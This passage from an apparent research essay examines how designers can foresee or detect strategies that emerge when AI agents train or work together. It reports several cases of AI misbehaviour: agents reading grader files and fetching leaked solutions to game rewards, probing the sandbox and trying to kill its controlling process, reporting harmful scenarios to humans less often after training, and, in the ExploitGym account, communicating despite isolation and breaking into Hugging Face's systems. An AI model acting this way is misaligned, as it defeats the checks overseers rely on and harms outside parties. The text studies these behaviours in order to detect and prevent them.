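Many probes began to improve around step 32,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps. Its judgment of positions began to reflect the value of the pieces at about step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility from about step 32,000. Its openings changed at nearly the same time, with the probability it gave to four common replies to the king's-pawn opening rising from 20% to 80% between steps 25,000 and 60,000. The probes therefore gave little advance warning. A designer who checked only every 100,000 steps would have missed all of these changes as they happened.

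Training runs with similar probe results can still play differently. A second run developed the concepts in much the same way as the first. But when the researchers compared four runs on the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two favored one standard reply and two favored another, each with a probability between 86% and 93%.

A more basic limit is that somebody has to supply the concepts to probe for. Chess players have spent centuries naming theirs, but nobody had a probe for box surfing. McGrath and colleagues add that a probe shows only a correlation, so the network may be using something that tends to accompany the concept instead of the concept itself.

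*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) went further and searched AlphaZero for chess concepts without a predefined list. It kept those that another program could learn and that differed from human play, then had four leading grandmasters study examples. This is encouraging, but few training environments have human experts of comparable skill.

### Regular audits of a training run

Zarov and colleagues describe an unusually thorough scheme for monitoring a run. While Avalon-M1's teams of agents trained, the researchers audited their sessions every one to three days. Each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. They extracted every tool result, reward and error, and applied four kinds of check:

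- Invariants, such as that a session ends only once and that every reward is a finite number.
- Health rates, meaning the share of sessions lost to technical failures.
- Signatures of known tricks, such as commands that read the grader's files or download code from the internet.
- Scores, where they looked for many sessions with exactly the same score and examined the three best sessions in each environment.

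For those best sessions, they reconstructed the agents' submissions from the record of edits and checked what the submissions did. They confirmed every finding against the raw logs before acting on it. The platform records each tool call outside the sandbox, where agents cannot alter the record.

The score checks matter most for unforeseen strategies, because they work even when nobody knows the trick in advance. The compiler with stored answers would have topped its environment's list even if only one team had built it. Zarov and colleagues report that they first found many kinds of flaw in the agents' sessions rather than in code reviews. The 305 fixes they made during the run suggest that the earlier audits had left many flaws in place.

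This check would be less useful in a game scored only as a win or a loss, because a win by a strange new method would score the same as any other. The designer could instead look for unusually quick wins, or wins from positions from which agents usually lose.

### Reading the logs with language models

People cannot read thousands of long sessions, so researchers have begun using language models to read them. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a model learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and often betray one another. They had 6,400 game records from two training runs, and the model improved in only one of them.

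The researchers tried two ways of finding out what had changed. In the first, language models summarised each game, then each batch of games, and then proposed hypotheses about the whole run. The second used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, each ideally tied to one recognisable thing. They ran a separate model on the game records and used its features to tag passages of text. They then looked for features that became more or less common over training, and used a language model to group related ones.

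Each hypothesis was tested with a judge model, which was shown one short passage from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. A hypothesis passed if it helped the judge answer correctly.

| Source of hypothesis | Share that passed | Experts' average rating for helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries by language models | 21% (3 of 14) | 0.90 |
| Single features | 45% (9 of 20) | 0.63 |
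| Groups of features | 90% (26 of 29) | 0.85 |

The experts rated the summaries highest, but the summaries did worst in the test. The test may be somewhat unfair to them, since a passage of 250 tokens (a few paragraphs at most) can hardly show a plan that unfolds over a whole game. Still, designers should check a fluent account of what their agents have learned against the records. The features also had problems. When people tried the same task, one hypothesis raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points and another lowered it by 28.

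The method did detect a difference between the two runs before it appeared in their rewards. The runs earned similar rewards until the ninth batch, but their features began to differ at the sixth, 384 games earlier, because only the successful model was learning to use the command that ends a phase of the game. However, the researchers could compare a good run with a bad one and knew which was which. A designer with a single run would have to judge whether a change in the feature, or the lack of one, was a problem.

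Yan and colleagues also found the model sending duplicate messages. This was predictable from the reward formula, which gave 0.02 points for each message. The model also wrote duplicate entries in its private diary, which was harder to predict because they earned nothing. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had extended the rewarded habit to a similar action, and a simple text search confirmed that both kinds of duplicates increased together.

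### How long detection takes

Suppose a strategy appears in a fraction f of episodes, and the designer examines n episodes chosen at random. The chance that she sees it at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of episodes with the strategy | 100 examined | 1,000 examined | 10,000 examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

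For a 95% chance, she needs about 3/f episodes, or 3,000 for a strategy that appears once in a thousand.

If an audit of Avalon-M1 samples 10,000 sessions spread evenly over the run's 147 environments, it covers about 68 from each. A trick that occurs in 1% of one environment's sessions then has only an even chance of being in the sample. With 100,000 sessions, it is almost certain to be there, but a person or program still has to recognise it.

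A successful strategy also spreads as agents learn it, so the delay in detecting it depends on how fast it spreads. Suppose a new strategy first appears in one episode in a million and doubles in frequency every 5 million episodes. A designer who watches 100 random episodes at the start and after each doubling would need to wait 70 million episodes to have more than a 95% chance of having seen it. By then, it would occur in about 1.6% of episodes. At the speed of the original hide-and-seek runs, about 3.9 million episodes an hour, this would take about 18 hours.

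Watching ten times as many episodes cuts the delay only from 70 million to 55 million episodes, because a tenfold larger sample is worth a little over three doublings, at 5 million episodes each. If she recognises the strategy only half the times she sees it, the delay grows by 5 million episodes.

A program that checked every episode would very probably find the strategy within the first 5 million. But it would need a rule for recognising the strategy, so someone would still have to choose what to measure. It is probably sensible to run general counters that take little compute on every episode, and have people or language models examine the episodes that look odd.

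### Can detection replace foresight?

Relying on detection has some advantages. It examines the actual learner and its actual opponents, so it doesn't depend on how closely a pilot run or a trained attacker resembles them. Kramnik didn't need a list of expected differences to notice that one copy of AlphaZero handled its king better. The response can also be automatic, as when Xiaomi's grader gave no reward for confirmed cheating.

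The main weakness of detection during training is that the agents already have the capability when the designer finds it. She can return to an earlier saved copy, but in the example above, going back to where the strategy first appeared would lose 18 hours of training. The same reward will probably lead the agents to the strategy again unless she changes something else. Changing the environment may lead to a different exploit, as happened when agents that could no longer find leaked solutions in the sandbox fetched them from the internet.

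Late detection is also acceptable only if the strategy does no harm in the meantime. In 25 of Avalon-M1's environments, agents probed the platform they were running on, for instance by trying to kill the process that controlled their sandbox. Zarov and colleagues report that such attempts ended only the agents' own sessions. The sandbox limited the damage before any audit took place. A designer who relies on detection therefore has to predict at least how much damage the agents could do before she notices, and isolate them accordingly.

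However, finding one strategy can make the next one easier to foresee. In hide-and-seek, the hiders began locking every box about 78 million episodes after box surfing emerged. Designers who noticed surfing promptly would have had up to 20 hours to work out how the hiders would respond and write down a forecast.

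## Language-model agents trained or deployed among other agents

The hide-and-seek agents started with no knowledge and learned all their behavior by playing the game. Language-model agents have already learned from much of what people have written, and they increasingly work alongside other agents. Sometimes one designer trains the whole group, but often she controls only one agent and the others run on models she did not help make.

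### What human knowledge changes

In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe a language-model agent as a model plus a harness, the program that calls the model, runs its tool calls and manages its notes. They add that learning increasingly happens during use as well as during training. The agent acts by writing text, so its possible actions include any command or message it can write.

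In some ways this makes a language model's strategies easier to foresee. The guard in the courier game had to find twelve moves in the right order by chance, whereas a model that has read about barricades might try one immediately. Its strategies are also more likely to have names already, so a designer can start from a list of human practices. The designer can also observe the model in the environment before training it further. Zarov and colleagues cite an Anthropic document in which a hundred copies of Claude Opus 5.5, with only messaging tools to organise themselves, formed two tiers on tasks in formal mathematics, with about a dozen helpers leading others. On a different kind of task, copies of the same model did not form tiers.

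On the other hand, the strategies of language-model agents may be harder to anticipate because these agents have a much larger action space. A list of 36 combinations was enough to cover box surfing, but nobody can write a comparable list for an agent with a command line. Discoveries can also spread without any training, since one language model can describe a new trick to another in a single message, whereas in self-play the trick spreads through many policy updates. These agents may also have been exposed to descriptions of the test they are taking, which could affect their behavior alongside the actual reward.

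The human knowledge in a language model probably makes it easier to predict what kind of strategy will emerge but harder to predict when. If a strategy is possible and an inventive person would think of it, a designer should assume that a capable language model can find it. She can rely much less on the search being too long for the strategy to appear in her run.

### Training a company of agents

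Avalon-M1, the run whose environments needed 305 fixes, is the most detailed experiment on what language-model agents learn from working together. Zarov and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model for 200 steps to work as a small company. One copy acts as chief executive, plans the organisation and hires up to eight specialists. All the agents use the same weights, share files and a message board, and can read one another's full records. Each gets the same credit for what the company earned. A deadline, two hours at first and just over five by the end of training, makes it worthwhile to divide the work.

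This is an autocurriculum among teammates, since each update to the policy also changes every agent's teammates. For example, hiring a reviewer becomes more useful once the other agents have learned to act on reviews. The challenges are endogenous in Leibo and colleagues' sense because they arise within the team.

| Measure | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Lead roles, as a share of hires in software builds | About 1% | 11% |
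| Organisations with at least one peer review | 40% | 67% |
| Hires with a reviewing job title | 13% | 26% |
| Opening plans that split the code by component | 71% | 36% |
| Opening plans with one main builder, then testing and review | 22% | 49% |
| Teams in which a specialist plans or offers to help a colleague | 10% | Nearly 60% |

Similar changes appeared on tasks not used in training. On the benchmark EdgeBench, for instance, the share of hires with "lead" in their job title rose from about 2% to 8.2%.

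The share of lead roles stayed at about 1% for the first 80 steps. A pilot 40% as long as the full run would therefore have shown almost no sign of the hierarchy.

The designers had also built in a good deal of organisation. The harness always supplied a chief executive, and the reward included a penalty for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed. The model had also already been trained on text about lead engineers and code review. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge both sources of bias. Training seems to have selected among familiar human practices more than it produced new ones, so a designer could have listed all of these practices in advance but would have had more trouble predicting which ones would grow.

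### Organisational economics and the lead who builds

Economists have long had reasons to expect hierarchy. The nine agents in a full company would need 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 channels to all talk to one another, while a reporting tree needs only eight. Roy Radner argued in 1993 that managers save time by summarising their subordinates' work for the level above. Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont argued in 1994 that when processing information takes time, the efficient network usually has a hub through which others' information passes.

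Zarov and colleagues compared two simple formulas with the share of working time that agents spent on coordination. If each channel takes a fraction c of an agent's time, n agents spend

c(n − 1) if everyone talks to everyone, or 2c(n − 1)/n if they use a reporting tree

Going from two agents to nine multiplies the first figure by 8 and the second by about 1.8. The measured share rose from 12% to 30%, a factor of 2.5, and the tree fits the whole curve much better. The lead was also a hub, as Bolton and Dewatripont's argument implies. In software teams, specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as a peer's, and the chief executive read it 25 times as often as other specialists' records.

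Radner's account of what a manager does fits less well, because leads mainly built the software. They made twice as many work-producing tool calls as other specialists, and only 6.5% of their calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the others. Perhaps they didn't need to write many summaries, because the chief executive could read their records directly. Zarov and colleagues find a closer match in Fred Brooks's book on software projects, which describes a "surgical team" where one programmer does the central work and the others support him.

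These theories are decades older than the experiment, so its results cannot have influenced them, but Zarov and colleagues chose which theory to compare after they had observed the pattern. The lead agent built things itself, which matched Brooks's surgeon, but if it had summarised, it would have matched Radner's manager. A designer who had read the same books before the run could reasonably have predicted a hub, but would have had little basis for predicting what the hub would spend its time on.

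Zarov and colleagues formed one of their hypotheses before testing it. They first found that the amount of code grew slowly with the number of specialists N, as N to the power 0.41. They suspected that this was because many tasks had a fixed target, such as rebuilding an existing library, and that code would grow faster on open-ended tasks. When they labelled the environments and fitted the two kinds separately, the exponent was 0.66 for open-ended tasks and 0.31 for the others, so doubling the number of specialists gave about 58% more code on open-ended tasks and 24% more on the others. The prediction could have failed, which makes it better evidence than the match with Brooks. But they tested it on the same run that had suggested it, lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and the count leaves out the chief executive. They say the comparison needs refitting with the whole organisation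 included.

### Cooperation and reports to humans

Zarov and colleagues also tested ten saved copies of the model, from step 50 to step 200, in games and scenarios that were not part of its training. In a public goods game, where each player can keep its money or contribute to a pot that benefits everyone, average contributions rose from 49% of the money at step 50 to 81% at step 100, then fell to 31% at step 150 and ended at 51%. Such swings make extrapolation risky. A designer who had stopped at step 100 would have forecast a generous model, and comparing only the first and last copies would have shown little change. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

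In a stag hunt, eight agents each choose between a safe reward and a larger one that they get only if at least six of them take the risk. Over training, the share of agents taking the risk fell from 98% to 56%, and the share of successful hunts fell from 99% to 49%. If each agent had independently taken the risk 56% of the time, only about 24% of hunts would have succeeded. The agents' choices were therefore correlated, and someone who accurately forecast how often each agent would take the risk, but assumed independence, would have wrongly forecast how often the group would succeed. In their written reasoning, the agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed reward, but they did not become more openly selfish.

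Three further scenarios gave agents a chance to do harm and a way to report the problem to people outside the group.

| Scenario | Harmful act | Reports to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control from a human committee | No agent did it in 300 runs | In every run at step 50, in at most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Joining other agents in a cyberattack | No agent joined | In 77% of runs at step 50, 20% at step 100, at most 3% from step 150 |
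| Signing a doctored safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused | By 68% of engineers at step 50, 36–38% at steps 165–170, 53% at step 200 |

A designer who tested only for refusal would have seen no change. The agents usually still recognised the problem in their reasoning, but in the cyberattack scenario the share of runs in which any agent considered alerting a human fell to 70% at step 200.

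It is unclear whether she could have predicted the decline from the reward. Training rewarded results inside the company but not reports to outsiders. Zarov and colleagues suggest this as the cause, but they proposed it after seeing the results and note that their experiments do not isolate it. It also does not explain why reporting of the doctored safety report largely recovered under the same reward. In the cyberattack scenario, the agents that applied the pressure ran on a different version of the model for the last three copies, though reporting had already collapsed by then. The earliest copy tested had already trained for 50 steps, so the results don't show how often the model reported before training.

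Unrewarded behaviour can also grow. Jiang and colleagues did not include persuasion, empathy or compromise in their conversational model's reward, yet these improved more than the scores that were included. A designer therefore cannot predict whether a behaviour will increase or decrease just from knowing that it is unrewarded. Zarov and colleagues plan to reward reporting in later work, which would be a fairer test of their explanation because they have stated it in advance.

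### A boundary calculated from the payoffs

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game for which theory gives an exact prediction. Each of two agents has to choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only its partner can find out which. Finding out costs the partner k and the chance to do a job of its own worth 0.35. In the version that tests the theory most directly, a script plays the partner, and the team succeeds only if the agent pays to look. Success is worth 1 in total, and the agent receives a share α of it. Looking therefore pays if

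α > 0.35 + k

With k = 0.10, for example, an agent that cares only about its own payoff should look when its share is above 0.45. The formula has no constants that could be adjusted afterwards to fit the results.

Malenfant collected 3,015 decisions from each of five models, at nine values of k. GPT-5.6 Sol, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 switched close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013, 0.024 and 0.030. Nemotron looked in none of the 405 decisions just below the boundary and in 404 of the 405 just above it. Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 looked more than half the time throughout the tested range, so they had no boundary to measure. Fable looked in 97.9% of the decisions where it lost by looking. It had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and its explanations sometimes included the loss but put its partner's safety first.

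This result is more encouraging than the earlier study in which translating a prisoner's dilemma into Vietnamese changed how much the players cooperated. For three of the five models, a designer could have used the theory to predict the switching point closely. But she would have had to test each model to learn which three the theory fit, though testing takes little effort in a game this small.

After optimisation, success was no longer linked to looking. Malenfant used GEPA, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions in light of its scores. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which it looked fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, and the new instructions relied on that pattern. The success rate fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern, and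 to zero when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one.

Malenfant deliberately put the pattern there to see whether a policy would use it. A designer who had created it by accident could have found it by scoring a rule that always takes the second-best option without looking. That check resembles submitting a constant answer to a grader and needs no language model.

### The same models in different company

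Tests with a scripted partner can be poor predictors of behaviour with a live one. Fable almost always paid to look when its partner was scripted. When two copies of Fable played the full game, they looked only 55.6% of the time when looking was free and 5.6% when it cost 0.15, and the team never succeeded. The two versions of the game also divide the reward differently, so the change of partner may not fully explain the gap.

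*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied, on a larger scale, how agents are affected by the other agents around them. It ran five simulated towns for 15 days of real time, all with the same roles and starting conditions. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed the models. Agents could move among more than 40 places, use over 120 tools, and keep diaries and records of their relationships. They could also vote on proposals, which passed with 70% support and could permanently change the town.

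Outcomes ranged from stable government by discussion to the loss of the whole population. Agents in the mixed town also behaved differently from agents with the same model in a town where every agent used that model. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people want, depends partly on the population around it.

There was only one town of each kind, so these results can't separate the effect of the model from chance. The agents also read live news and weather, and small differences could have grown over 15 days. Running several towns per model would show whether, for example, one model's towns usually collapse. The finding that an agent's behavior depends on the other agents around it is more believable than any particular outcome, partly because Malenfant's results also support it.

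Akkil and colleagues also report that the towns had visibly diverged within the first week, and suggest that early records might predict long-run outcomes. However, they noticed the divergence after they knew how the towns had ended. A proper test would have forecasters read records from the first week of a new set of towns and record their predictions before the second week begins. Early signs may also be hard to detect, as in Avalon-M1, where the hierarchy was nearly invisible for the first 80 steps.

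### Agents that should have been isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on several of its models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Together they reached goals that none could have reached alone, so testing one agent at a time would have understated what the group could do.

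OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the July runs as evaluations. Evaluations do not normally train the model, so the agents' weights were presumably fixed. The agents could still adapt to one another by reading messages, and according to METR, more than 50 had joined in within a few hours of the first message. New behaviour spread among them, though this was not strictly an autocurriculum of agents in training.

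OpenAI reports that it had trained the model behind most of the July activity during a period when agents already had an unintended way to communicate. Unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to that model. OpenAI believes this behaviour generalised from training in which agents were allowed to work together. That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI does not present it as the result of a controlled comparison.

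The general kind of behaviour was foreseeable, and people had already seen it before the attack. Agents began leaving notes for one another during training on 12 May, about two months earlier. An internal team noticed such messages in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the system and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents found a new way to communicate the next day. OpenAI says the significance of the communication had not been apparent to the leaders handling the response.

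Most of what went wrong was therefore that staff didn't act on what they had seen. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) makes a similar judgement. Hindsight may make the failure look plainer than it was, since the accounts pick out the alerts that mattered and don't say how many others led nowhere. But once staff had seen isolated agents communicate, they could easily have predicted that it would happen again. It is less clear that anyone could have predicted an attack on an outside company. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the incident (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Planned Obsolescence).

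Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and according to OpenAI, these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The developers could have run such a test by listing the unsolved tasks beforehand, giving them to a small group of agents and counting any contact between them. This would have been an inexpensive way to look for communication, though a small group might not have gone on to attack anyone.

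The other detail makes prediction harder. In their reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, and many agents already had an answer that would have passed. They kept going, in some cases for days, without improving their score. A designer who had calculated which actions increased the real reward would have expected them to stop. When agents can read and reason about their own test, the designer also has to predict their mistaken beliefs about it.

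Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read the records. Their investigation did not cover the earlier events in training, so the account of the warning signs comes from OpenAI alone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants outsiders to be able to investigate after such incidents, including whether training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. Judging how early the misbehaviour could have been predicted would require answers to both.

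### From self-play to deployment

An agent in public use meets other agents unlike any it trained with. Some methods for anticipating strategies still work in this setting. Testing what a tool or sandbox allows gives the same result regardless of which other agents are present. The results on trained adversaries apply even more directly, because a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed between updates. An outsider can therefore probe the model repeatedly, much as researchers did with KataGo, but its developer can run the same search first.

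The warning about strategies that work only with familiar partners also applies to language-model agents. When researchers paired pricing algorithms with sellers from other runs, most of their high prices disappeared. Teamwork may also depend on familiar partners. Avalon-M1's model scored 3.6 points higher on average across 16 benchmarks as a company of up to nine agents than as a single agent in the same harness. Two other models, in companies made up of their own copies, scored 2.7 and 5.2 points lower than they did alone. Zarov and colleagues caution that the unfamiliar harness may explain these lower scores. The comparison also does not show how Avalon-M1's agents would perform with unfamiliar partners, which is the case that matters in deployment.

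Forecasts that depend on controlling the whole group of agents do not carry over to deployment. In self-play, a designer knows that later opponents will develop from the current ones. She can choose a learning rule that converges, repeat the run with another seed, or start a pilot run late in the expected sequence of strategies. In deployment, another company can replace its model overnight, which may change which strategy works best.

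Testing every possible group is hardly practical either. A town of ten agents, each running one of four models, has 286 possible mixes, and only four of them contain a single model. A designer can sample some of the mixed groups and make conditional forecasts, such as what her agent will do if most of its neighbours stop cooperating. She can test that forecast with scripted neighbours or with other companies' current models, but she cannot observe the people and systems that determine how likely the condition is.

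Detecting an unwanted strategy also helps less after deployment. A designer who notices one during training can restore an earlier copy of every agent. Once the agents are deployed, she can withdraw her own, but the others may keep what they learned from it in their notes.
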